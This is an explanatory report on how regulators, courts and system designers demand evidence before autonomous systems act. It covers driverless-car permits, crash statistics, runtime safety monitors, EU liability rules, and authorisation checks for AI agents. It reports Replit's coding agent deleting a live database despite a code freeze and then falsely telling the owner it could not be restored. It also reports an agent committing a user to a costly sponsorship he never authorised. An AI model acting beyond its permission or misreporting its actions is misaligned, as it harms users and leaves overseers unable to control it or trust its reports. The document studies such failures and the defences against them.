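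After the suspension, Cruise bore the burden of proof. It had to stop commercial operations until it had "demonstrated to the department" that it had corrected the deficiencies. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date, so service would remain suspended if nobody could show whether the software was now safe. Cruise could ask for a hearing within five days, but the cars had to stay off the road in the meantime.

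The CPUC had requested information on 5 October and received the full video on 19 October. A staff member declared that Cruise had volunteered nothing to the CPUC before then. Cruise offered to settle for $75,000, and the CPUC asked in a ruling why it shouldn't pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the details. Cruise paid the larger sum, according to Claims Journal (2024). That fine was trivial for a company backed by General Motors. The loss of the permit was a much stronger reason to be candid, since a regulator that doubts a company's evidence can wait for better evidence. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

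### The permit rules in California and Britain

Under rules California adopted on 28 April 2026, an ordinary driverless car's driving system must cover 50,000 test miles with a driver on board and another 50,000 without one before a company can deploy the car commercially (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Heavy trucks, which the state used to exclude, need 500,000 miles in each phase.

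The company must also describe a safety case. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the case must cover failures of individual parts, situations the design can't handle even when every part works, cybersecurity, daily operation and the particular risks of AI. The company's testing must then "satisfy the department" that the driving system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". "Exacerbating injury" would cover the second movement of the Cruise car. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk". As in Utah's prescription pilot, the company knows it bears the burden of proof but not how much proof will be enough.

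The California DMV asks a company to describe its case rather than submit all the evidence behind it. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous, and that no single standard covers automated driving. The DMV can consult outside experts and ask for more information. This is a reasonable way for a small group of officials to handle a large file, but a summary can omit an unfavourable test. The main protections are that the company signs its reports under penalty of perjury and that the DMV can suspend a permit immediately for misrepresentation.

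A company must obtain an amended permit before it makes any of seven changes, including serving a new area, using a new type of road and raising the top speed by more than 15 mph. For an ordinary car, this usually requires another 25,000 test miles. New driving software is not on the list, so an update that changes how the cars drive within their existing limits doesn't seem to require new test miles. That allows a company to fix a dangerous fault quickly, but its permit may then be based on test miles driven with software it no longer uses.

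The new rules give the DMV milder options than the suspension it imposed on Cruise. It can reduce the size of a company's fleet, close part of its operating area, limit its hours or require a person on board. The company must explain how it has dealt with the problem, and any restriction remains until the DMV is satisfied.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to publish safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself. Under the draft principles, a self-driving vehicle would have to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). A consultation on the draft ran until 9 September 2026. In October 2025, TaxiPoint reported that the government planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

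Operators don't have to wait that long, because regulations in force since 15 May 2026 allow permits for passenger services. A pilot scheme opened for applications a week later and is expected to carry its first passengers before the end of the year. Local taxi licensing authorities must consent to any service that resembles a taxi (UK government, *Automated passenger service permits*, 2026), whereas the city of San Francisco could only object.

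### How many miles prove that a fleet is safe

Suppose human drivers are involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, just below the range of 1.1 to 1.4 that *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives for the United States since 2014. How many miles must a driverless fleet drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher?

The rule of three, with miles in place of trials, gives the required distance *n*:

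*n* ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. With a less safe human benchmark of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, about 224 million miles without a death would be enough. If careful and competent drivers cause half as many deaths as the average driver, the British standard would require about 550 million miles without a death, but nobody keeps separate death statistics for careful drivers.

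California's 100,000 test miles provide almost no evidence about the risk of death. A fleet 100 times as deadly as human drivers would be expected to kill 0.109 people over that distance, which gives it a 90% chance of killing no one. The test miles can still reveal common faults, such as cars that stop for no reason, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case for faults that are rare and fatal.

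The figure of 275 million miles also assumes that the fleet causes no deaths, which no large fleet can keep up forever. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54.5 deaths and the fleet about 43.6. That gap of 10.9 is just large enough to pass a one-sided 95% test, which requires 1.645 times the normal variation in the fleet's count (6.6, the square root of 43.6). A regulator that required this proof before granting a permit would never grant one, since the company needs the permit to drive the miles. If the fleet was in fact 20% safer, leaving those miles to human drivers would mean about 11 more deaths. But if the regulator waives the proof and the fleet is worse than human drivers, the people killed will include pedestrians who never agreed to take part.

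### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 170.7 million miles with no human driver by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would be expected to have about 2.2 deaths over 200 million miles and would have an 11% chance of having none, so even a record with no deaths would not have shown with 95% confidence that Waymo's death rate was lower than the human rate.

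Ordinary crashes are more common, so a fleet's rate can be compared with that of human drivers much sooner. At the national average of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about 15 in 7.1 million miles. A fleet with the same crash rate would have about a 2% chance of having 7 or fewer over that distance.

The main results use a benchmark adjusted for where Waymo drives:

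| Waymo's miles | What the researchers counted | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 55% |
| 7.1 million | Vehicles in crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for property damage | 88% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for bodily injury | 92% |

The reductions in claims were slightly smaller, at 86% and 90%, when compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo and produced the 7.1-million-mile study, later extended it to 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction they found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

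These comparisons depend heavily on the human benchmark. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company's own account, acknowledged that a valid comparison is difficult, partly because human data rarely match the streets and conditions in which the cars operate. Drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, whereas a company operating driverless cars must report its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet has 2.0 crashes per million miles and the police record 2.1 for human drivers. The fleet's crash rate appears 5% lower. If the police hear of only 60% of human crashes, the true human rate is 3.5 and the fleet's rate is 43% lower. Kusano and colleagues corrected for underreporting, so part of their result depends on an estimate of unreported crashes.

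A comparison between driverless cars and human drivers also has to count the same thing for both. If 100 people die in 100 two-car crashes over 10 billion miles, there is one death per 100 million miles, but two cars per 100 million miles are in a fatal crash. Comparing the rate of driverless cars in fatal crashes with the rate of deaths in crashes of human-driven cars would make the driverless fleet look about twice as dangerous as it is.

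*Where ADS Crashes Differ* doesn't need mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report driverless crashes to the federal regulator. Its results on intersections are in the same direction as Waymo's, but it can't measure how often the cars crash, so a fleet with a reassuring mix of crashes could still crash far too often.

Waymo's employees produced much of the evidence, so outsiders have good reason to repeat the work. Still, the insurance results suggest that these taxis probably injure fewer people than human drivers would in the same districts. Claimants have a strong incentive to report injuries, and the human benchmark would have to be ten times too high to erase a 90% reduction. The claims data come from San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, so they provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. They also average over several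 versions of the software, including some that Waymo has replaced.

### A check on each command

A good record doesn't prevent a fatal choice in a situation the car has never met. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that design, testing and verification before launch cannot guarantee that a vehicle will encounter only what its developers expected. Runtime assurance adds a check while the vehicle is operating. In the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains, it works as follows:

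1. A complex controller, which may contain neural networks that nobody can fully verify, proposes a command such as "accelerate".
2. A simple monitor checks whether the car would still meet a safety condition.
3. If it would, the command goes through to the engine, brakes and steering.
4. If it wouldn't, a switch hands control to a simple fallback controller, which might brake in the current lane.

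The vehicle therefore uses the fallback unless a command is justified before it takes effect. The developer must still show that the arrangement works, but this is easier because engineers can verify a small monitor and a basic braking program much more thoroughly than a neural network.

The monitor has to intervene while the fallback can still succeed. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the states from which the fallback can always succeed. If the fallback is to brake at 4 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. With a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead, the car is inside the recovery region because braking at once would stop it in time. At 45 metres it hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a collision.

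Some designs don't require anyone to verify the fallback in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the fallback's plans as it runs. The system always holds an escape plan that has passed the check, and it accepts a new command only if a safe plan would remain afterwards. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks provably kept groups of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) lets the complex controller leave the region where the fallback is known to work if it first shows that the manoeuvre is safe. The car can then do more, but its computer has to produce the proof within a fraction of a second.

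### The safe following distance

A monitor needs a condition it can calculate. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out that a car boxed in by traffic can't stop another driver from hitting it, so the condition can't be that the car is never in a crash. The paper proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty to drive with care into formulas. If all the vehicles involved follow the rules, they provably won't collide, a guarantee that *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes as a mathematical theorem.

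The rule for following another car assumes the worst. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum gap as

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *ρa*)²/(2*b*ᵣ) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_f).

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the rear car's response time, *a* is its greatest acceleration during that time, *b*ᵣ is the braking it can be relied on to achieve, and *b*_f is the hardest braking of the front car. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response takes 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², and the braking is 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car:

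- During the response, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.1 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.

The gap must be at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving. If the actual gap is 41 metres and the complex controller commands a move two metres closer, the monitor blocks it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that if the gap is already too short, the car must make what RSS calls the proper response. In this case, the car must start braking at 4 m/s² or harder within half a second.

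The required gap depends on the values the developer chooses. If a wet road reduces the rear car's reliable braking to 3 m/s², the gap rises to about 59 metres. If the developer assumes 6 m/s², it falls to 22 metres. A developer that wants its taxis to move quickly through traffic has an incentive to choose optimistic values, and the theorem will hold for those values whether or not the brakes achieve them. The values therefore belong in the safety case, where a reviewer can ask for the brake tests.

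### Where the check fails

The monitor can only use the distances it receives. If the true gap is 35 metres and the sensors report 41, the monitor can work correctly and still approve a dangerous command. If the software fails to detect the car in front, the monitor has no gap to calculate. A second computer doesn't help if it reads the same faulty data. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore pairs the neural network with a safety component at the perception stage, rather than only at the brakes. This is meant to make it less likely that both components make the same mistake, but it can't detect something that no sensor picked up.

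Other drivers can also break the condition. When a car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the gap falls far below 40 metres, although the driverless car did nothing wrong. The fallback should brake, but braking as hard as possible could cause a rear-end collision. Leaving a large gap in dense traffic also leads more drivers to cut in. The original RSS paper discusses this problem and requires that the rules not make the car so defensive that it confuses other drivers or blocks the road.

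The most difficult failures occur when the fallback is dangerous. Stopping is usually the safest response to doubt, but not on a railway crossing, in the fast lane of a motorway or in front of a fire station. California requires companies to describe how a car reaches a "minimal risk condition" after a failure, which can include moving out of traffic. This is usually good advice, but it is close to what the Cruise car did when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. The car should have stayed where it was unless it had evidence that nobody was beneath it. In a tunnel fire, moving might be the right default. A monitor that checks only the complex controller's commands leaves untested the riskiest assumption, that the fallback is safe, so a sound design also has to check the fallback's commands against the situation.

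### Proof after a crash in Europe

If these safeguards fail, an injured person ordinarily has to prove her claim, even though the manufacturer holds the logs. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products makes that easier for her, and it counts software as a product. It applies only to products that companies first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, so a car already in service by then stays under the old rules.

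Suppose a driverless taxi that a manufacturer first supplied in 2027 turns across a cycle lane in Hamburg and breaks a cyclist's leg. She must prove that the taxi was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume a defect in any of these situations:

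- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The cyclist shows that the taxi broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is of a kind typical of that defect. A wider presumption for complex technology applies if she has the evidence but would still face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link. She then needs to show only that it is likely. This should help most in countries such as Germany, where the judge in a civil case must normally be fully convinced. It may change little in Ireland, where claimants already need to show only that their case is more likely than not.

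The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, though the Directive doesn't specify how strong its evidence must be. A company that showed a court only the first part of a collision video would risk the presumption of a defect, but only if somebody discovered that the rest existed, as California's DMV did only when another agency told it.

The test is whether the taxi provided the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The court has to consider all the circumstances, so it may be relevant if the manufacturer's fleet injures 90% fewer people than human drivers, but a fleet can be excellent on average and still have a fault in the way it turns across cycle lanes. Statistics can also help the injured person. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 case about Boston Scientific's pacemakers and heart defibrillators, in which the EU's Court of Justice allowed courts to treat every device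 in a group with an abnormally high failure rate as defective, without proof that the particular patient's device was faulty.

The manufacturer must prove its defences. It can ordinarily escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product, but not if the cause was software, or a missing safety update, that remained under its control. It can't cap the claim in its terms of service, as Doctronic tried to do in Utah. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Its safety case would be evidence on that point. A record of thorough challenges would support the defence, but a record showing that the company dismissed a reviewer's question about what happens when the taxi turns across a cycle lane would support the cyclist's claim.

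## AI agents on live systems: evidence required at the moment of execution

California requires a company to get a permit before its driverless cars can carry paying passengers, but an AI coding agent needs only the right password to change a company's live database. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr.

According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to do nothing without his permission. The agent ran a database command anyway. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but when he tried the restore function, it worked. When he asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked, which is weak evidence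 of what caused the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically and to add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

### What someone should have shown first

Before the command ran, somebody should have established four facts without relying on the agent's word:

| Fact | Who or what could confirm it |
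|---|---|
| Whether the command would change the live database or a test copy | The hosting platform |
| That the freeze was over, or that the owner had made an exception | A record that only the owner can change |
| That a recent backup existed and that restoring from it worked | The backup service |
| That the command would remove only what the owner wanted to remove | A trial run on a copy |

The freeze alone should have stopped the command, but Lemkin had announced it in a chat, which had no effect on the database's permissions. Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed for much the same reason.

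With a backup, a command can be run on weaker evidence that it is right. Suppose that wrongly deleting the database loses 100 hours of work without a backup and 2 hours with one, and that delaying a necessary change loses 1 hour. By the threshold formula, the command must have at least a 100/101 (about 0.99) probability of being right if there is no backup, but only 2/3 if there is one. A command that is 95% likely to be right should therefore go ahead only if there is a backup. The agent's own statement about restoring the data was false, so it would have been a bad basis for deciding which case applied.

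### Approval prompts

Many coding agents show the user a command and wait for permission before running it. According to Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code may ask for approval before it edits files, runs commands or tests, or sends network requests. OpenAI's Codex combines approvals with a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can reach.

Requiring approval by default is sensible, because an unapproved command doesn't run. But a prompt that displays a database command doesn't usually show whether a backup exists or whether a freeze is in force. The user has to find that out, and so gathers evidence that the agent should have provided.

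Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. They may still be reviewing carefully, since most of the proposals may deserve approval. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous commands. A careful user who rejects all 10, plus 60 others for ordinary reasons, approves 93%. A user who rejects 7% at random also approves 93%, but stops fewer than one dangerous command on average. As with the doctors who sign insurance denials, the useful measure of users' review is how many of the bad proposals they stop.

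A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that new users let the agent run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. This can work well when an agent goes wrong slowly, but a deletion may take less than a second, which leaves the user little time to interrupt it.

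On a long task, nobody can properly approve every action. If an agent takes 400 actions and each deserves 30 seconds of thought, the approvals take more than three hours, which may be longer than doing the job by hand. Microsoft has argued that an agent should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, similarly want checkpoints before changes that are serious and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when the action affects someone other than the user. They warn that constant prompts lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. (The clinicians who accepted wrong advice from a machine did so without hundreds of earlier prompts to wear them down.)

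Deciding when an agent should interrupt its user is difficult, though. *Magentic-UI* (2025), by Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, describes a Microsoft research prototype in which the user first accepts or edits a whole plan and later approves only high-stakes actions. The designers wanted the agent to ask for help or clarification as rarely as possible. They had no reliable way to tell when a question was worth the interruption, so they settled the rule by trial and error.

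Developers have also published much less about stopping an action than about recording it. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers. Thirty-seven of the 63 clearly showed records of what an agent did, but only 6 clearly showed where a checkpoint came, and only 4 showed whether anyone independent of the agent checked the result. Two covered recovery from a mistake, and one covered how an affected person could challenge it. The researchers chose documents unusually detailed about how agents run, so a typical document is probably less informative. Developers may have controls they haven't described, so the counts don't measure how many agents lack them.

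### From proof-carrying code to proof-carrying authorisation

A program can check the evidence for every action without fatigue, provided that the evidence is in a form it can check. In *Never the Number*, Zhelun Wu (2026) proposes designing such a check on the principle that a component that can make things up may influence which action the system proposes, but never which action it executes. Wu developed the principle for software that answers questions using company databases, and has experience running it only for that use.

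The idea of making the proposer supply checkable evidence is older than AI agents. In the 1990s the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code. Suppose an operating system has to run a stranger's small program, such as a network traffic filter. The stranger attaches a mathematical proof that the program never touches memory outside its own area. The operating system checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid, so nobody has to know or trust the stranger.

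This places the burden on the supplier, who also has the harder job, because finding a proof can take a lot of work while checking one is usually quick. For example, finding factors that show 8,051 is not prime takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

Proof-carrying authorisation applies the method to permissions. Suppose a hospital's server lets a member of staff open a ward's records if the ward manager agrees. A nurse who wants access submits a signed statement that she works at the hospital, another that the manager agrees, and the reasoning showing that these statements entitle her to open the records. The server only has to check the signatures and the reasoning. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a 2001 system of this kind, described by researchers at Princeton, as one of the foundations of its design.

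AI agents that prescribe drugs or move money need proof that they have permission to act. A proof about a program depends only on the program and the rules of the computer that runs it, but a proof of permission also depends on statements about the world. If one of those statements is that a manager agreed, and the manager never did, the proof fails even if its reasoning is flawless.

### A prescription that needs three signed statements

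In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), Salfeld-Nebgen lets an agent plan however it likes but gives it no power to carry out certain listed actions. A separate program, the hub, holds that power. The agent works as a courier that has to bring the hub its evidence:

1. The agent declares the action it intends to take. The hub issues a random identifier for this request and lists the evidence it requires.
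2. The agent contacts independent services. Each checks one fact and returns an attestation, which contains the fact, the identifier and an expiry time, all under the service's digital signature.
3. The agent submits the attestations. The hub verifies them and applies a fixed policy, which denies the request unless every condition holds.
4. If the policy permits the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. It records the decision and the evidence in a log designed to reveal later changes.

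The agent doesn't have the services' signing keys, so it can't write its own attestations.

In the paper's main medical example, a clinical agent concludes that a patient needs a controlled drug. It needs attestations from the patient's electronic health record, a service that checks for drug interactions, and a service that checks licences from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the agency that controls who may prescribe such drugs. The hub first confirms that each signature matches a key it already holds, that each attestation carries this request's identifier, and that none has expired or is missing. A single failure ends the request. The policy then requires that:

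- the interaction service has cleared the drug
- the DEA licence is valid
- the patient is at least 18
- the licence covers this class of drug, if it is a controlled one
- the release of the patient's earlier medical records has gone through, if she has transferred from another provider.

To meet the last condition, the agent needs a signed receipt from an earlier action that the hub also approved. The identifier stops the agent from using Monday's interaction check to support Tuesday's prescription. The expiry time limits how much can change between the check and the action.

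This example policy does not require evidence that the patient has the illness the drug treats or that the dose is right for her. The hub could therefore enforce every rule correctly and still issue a prescription for the wrong drug or dose.

A recently signed statement can also rest on old evidence. If a patient's last kidney test was two years ago, a laboratory could truthfully sign a statement today that her latest result was normal, but that result may no longer describe her kidneys. The policy would have to require a recent test date as well as an unexpired signature.

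The model still improves on Utah's prescription pilot in one respect, because whoever writes the policy must specify in advance what evidence is enough. The drawback is that the hub can't weigh a gap in the evidence against the harm of waiting. If a patient needs a drug urgently and her old records haven't arrived, the hub will deny the prescription unless someone has written a separate rule for emergencies. Technical failures will also cause denials. If each of the three services responds 99% of the time and their failures are independent, all three will respond about 97% of the time (0.99³). Of 10,000 justified prescriptions, about 300 would have to wait.

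Salfeld-Nebgen's other example is the release of new software to a live system. The agent needs signed results from an automated testing service, a code-review service and a security scanner. All tests must pass and together cover at least 80% of the code, two reviewers must approve, and no comments or serious security flaws may remain unresolved. Deletions need their own list of conditions, because well-tested code can still delete a database that has no backup. The release checks therefore might not have protected Lemkin's data.

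### EBL-Core's decision and its two layers of policy

Even good evidence can go out of date between the decision and the action, or someone may change the action after the decision. Wu and colleagues address this with EBL-Core, a specification for the last check before an AI-generated action takes effect. At its centre is a function that makes the decision:

Γ(*K*, *P*, *I*, *x*, *Ev*, *Ctx*, *t*) → (*d*, *r*, *π*).

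The inputs are:

- *K*, the root policy, and *P*, the operational policy
- *I*, the intent, a structured statement of what the agent may do
- *x*, one exact action with every detail filled in
- *Ev*, the evidence
- *Ctx*, the relevant circumstances, such as an account balance
- *t*, the time.

The outputs are the decision *d* (allow or deny), the reason *r*, and a derivation *π*, which records the steps from the inputs to the decision so that another program can check them. The function can't use anything outside its inputs, such as a hidden clock, a website or a language model. The same inputs therefore always give the same decision and reason, and an auditor can reproduce the decision months later.

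The paper follows a transfer from a company's account. The intent allows up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency designed to be worth one US dollar per unit, to go to an approved recipient called Alice. The agent proposes to send her 7,500, with a fee of no more than 25. Each policy sets its own conditions:

| | Root policy | Operational policy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum amount | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Evidence required | Alice is on the approved list, and the balance is sufficient | Enough approvers have agreed |

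The root policy also requires an active account and fixes the currency and the payment network. The action has to satisfy both policies, so the operational policy can add restrictions but can't remove any. A transfer of 9,500 would pass the root policy and fail the operational one. If a manager raised the operational limit to 12,000, the root limit of 10,000 would still apply.

A code freeze like Lemkin's could go in the root policy, where an instruction in a chat couldn't lift it. But anyone with authority to replace the root policy could still remove the freeze.

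### Why incomplete evidence never suffices

EBL-Core gives each required piece of evidence one of five labels: valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting. It allows an action only if every piece is valid. Any other label leads to a denial, however strong the rest of the evidence is. For example, if the approval for Alice's payment has expired, the payment is denied even if the balance is large.

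EBL-Core is especially strict when records conflict. Suppose three records show that the approvers agreed to a transfer and a fourth shows that one of them withdrew. A civil court could weigh the records and find it more likely than not that the approval stood. EBL-Core denies the transfer unless the policy already contains a rule that resolves the conflict. In effect, the proposer must prove every point separately, and the transfer is denied if any point remains in doubt.

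The labels still help the operator see whether it needs to request a missing approval, renew an expired one or investigate a conflict. The function is not allowed to fill any gap. New evidence starts a new decision, so nobody can quietly strengthen a weak request once the system has begun to consider it.

"Valid" means that a record meets the policy's requirements for its source, date and subject. It doesn't mean that the record is true.

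### A grant that works only once

The agent needs a separate grant to make the transfer, even after a decision to allow it. The system first records the decision and its conditions in a contract. It can then issue the grant, which permits this exact transfer once. When the agent presents the grant, the system rechecks the action, policy versions, evidence, circumstances and time. If someone has changed the recipient from Alice to Bob, the transfer no longer matches its digital fingerprint, and the system refuses it. A signed payment mandate protects its terms in a similar way.

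The grant begins as issued and ends as consumed, expired or revoked, after which it can't become usable again. But two requests may arrive at the same moment. If the system checks the grant for both requests before marking it as consumed, the company pays Alice 15,000 instead of 7,500. EBL-Core therefore requires the system to check the grant, mark it as consumed and make the transfer in one indivisible step.

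Rechecking the circumstances could slow a busy system. In the example, the circumstances include the version of the account's ledger, which an unrelated deposit would change. Suppose such changes occur at random, once every ten seconds on average, and the agent takes five seconds to use its grant. The chance that nothing changes in that time is e^−0.5, or about 61%. In the other 39% of cases, the agent would need a new decision for a transfer that was still justified. An operator could reduce the problem by including only the circumstances that matter, but someone would have to decide which ones those are.

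### What the tests covered

Wu and colleagues wrote a small program for this one kind of transfer. It gave the expected decision and reason in all 34 fixed test cases, which included badly formed requests and each type of faulty evidence. It also passed 15 lifecycle checks, including expiry, revocation and attempts to use a grant twice. In each of 100 trials, the program received 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, it received a request to revoke a grant at the same time as a request to use it, and no transfer followed a revocation.

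These results show that a program can follow the specification, but they provide little evidence about a real payment system. By the rule of three, 100 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% in similar trials. The program's design gives a better reason for confidence, because a single lock lets only one request at a time change the grant. But the lock and the grants exist in one computer's memory, so a bank that runs payments across several data centres would need another method.

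The independent check is also not fully independent. A second program verified each decision without calling the first, but the same team wrote both programs, which share the code that puts inputs into a standard form and fingerprints them. A mistake in that code could cause errors in both. During development, the two programs classified a request with no target differently, and the team changed them to match. The tests can therefore expose an ambiguity, but two separate companies might have resolved it differently.

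Both designs come from companies that build such tools. Salfeld-Nebgen works at metaphora.ai, and Wu and his co-authors work at Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology. Salfeld-Nebgen has published a proof-of-concept program, but his paper reports no test results for it. Neither paper reports a trial in a hospital, a bank or a software company, so they don't show how many bad actions these checks would stop or how many good ones they would delay.

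### False facts and mistaken intentions

The papers acknowledge limits to what their designs can establish. A signature proves who made a statement, but not that the statement is true. For example, an interaction service that uses an outdated list of drugs can sign a clearance for a dangerous combination. Salfeld-Nebgen calls the integrity of these services a foundational assumption.

Using several services doesn't solve this problem, because each one attests to a different fact. In the prescribing example, nobody checks the interaction service's answer. If three attestations each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, at least one is wrong in about 3% of requests. To detect a false clearance, the policy would need a second interaction service that uses a different data source.

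The declared intent can also be wrong. If a treasurer asks for a payment to one Alice and the software enters a different Alice who is also an approved recipient, EBL-Core will protect the wrong payment from any later change. It starts from the structured intent and doesn't check whether that intent matches the original request. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges the same limit and adds that several actions that each satisfy the policy can together cause harm.

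The check also protects a database only if every change to the database has to pass it. Wu and colleagues leave this to whoever installs the system and don't claim to guarantee it. An operator that wants to rely on the design has to examine the whole installation, much as a safety case for a driverless car has to cover more than the monitor on its brakes.

### Which actions should need evidence

These checks apply only once somebody decides that an action is serious enough to need one. Salfeld-Nebgen considers that decision, together with the choice of evidence, the main open problem, and sees it as a matter of judgment and accountability more than of technology.

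A check that catches every mistake is worthwhile when *qL* > *c*, where *q* is the probability that the proposed action is wrong, *L* is the time lost if it is, and *c* is the time the check takes. Suppose one command in 1,000 is wrong and a check takes two minutes. If a wrong command would destroy 100 hours of work, the expected loss is 6 minutes, so the check is worthwhile. If a mistake would take only an hour to repair, the expected loss is less than 4 seconds, and the check takes more time than it saves. The calculation is harder when the loss falls on someone else, because the operator may leave it out.

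Yao would require confirmation before any action that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. He points out that existing coding agents mostly ask before technically risky actions, such as running a command, and may not ask before promising to pay someone. His list is broad, since nearly every email affects a third party, and an agent that applied it literally would again ask users for confirmation too often.

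Another method is to decide before the agent starts what it will be able to do. In *AgenticOS* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work for Tencent, propose an operating system in which the agent must first declare the files, websites and tools its task requires. The system then gives it no means of doing anything else. The declaration also marks the points where a person must confirm an action, such as sending an email, releasing software or transferring money. An agent that had declared only a coding task would have had no command for deleting a live database. But people often don't know at the start what a task will require, so they may declare too much to avoid being interrupted later.

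### When the log is missing

If checks on an AI agent fail, or nobody installed any, a dispute over its actions can end up in court. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He told the organisers that he couldn't pay, and they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

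Yao uses this case to explain how a court could divide responsibility. The court would examine the agent's log for the original instruction, the negotiation, and any sign that Heyneman approved the payment. Yao argues that a general request for meetings shouldn't authorise a five-figure commitment, and that the developer or operator may be liable if it set no spending limit and required no confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to make contracts, he would bear part of the blame.

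If the company kept no log, the customer would ordinarily bear the loss, as with the non-refundable ticket. Yao proposes that missing or selective logs should count as evidence of a defective design, and that they can justify either an adverse inference against whoever controlled the logging or a shift in the burden of proof to that party. In an adverse inference, the court assumes that the missing record would have hurt that party's case. If the burden shifted, the company would have to show that the customer approved the commitment.

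Shifting the burden would give companies a strong reason to keep records. The EU's new product liability rules already do something similar when a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. Yao's proposal would also cover evidence that the company never created.

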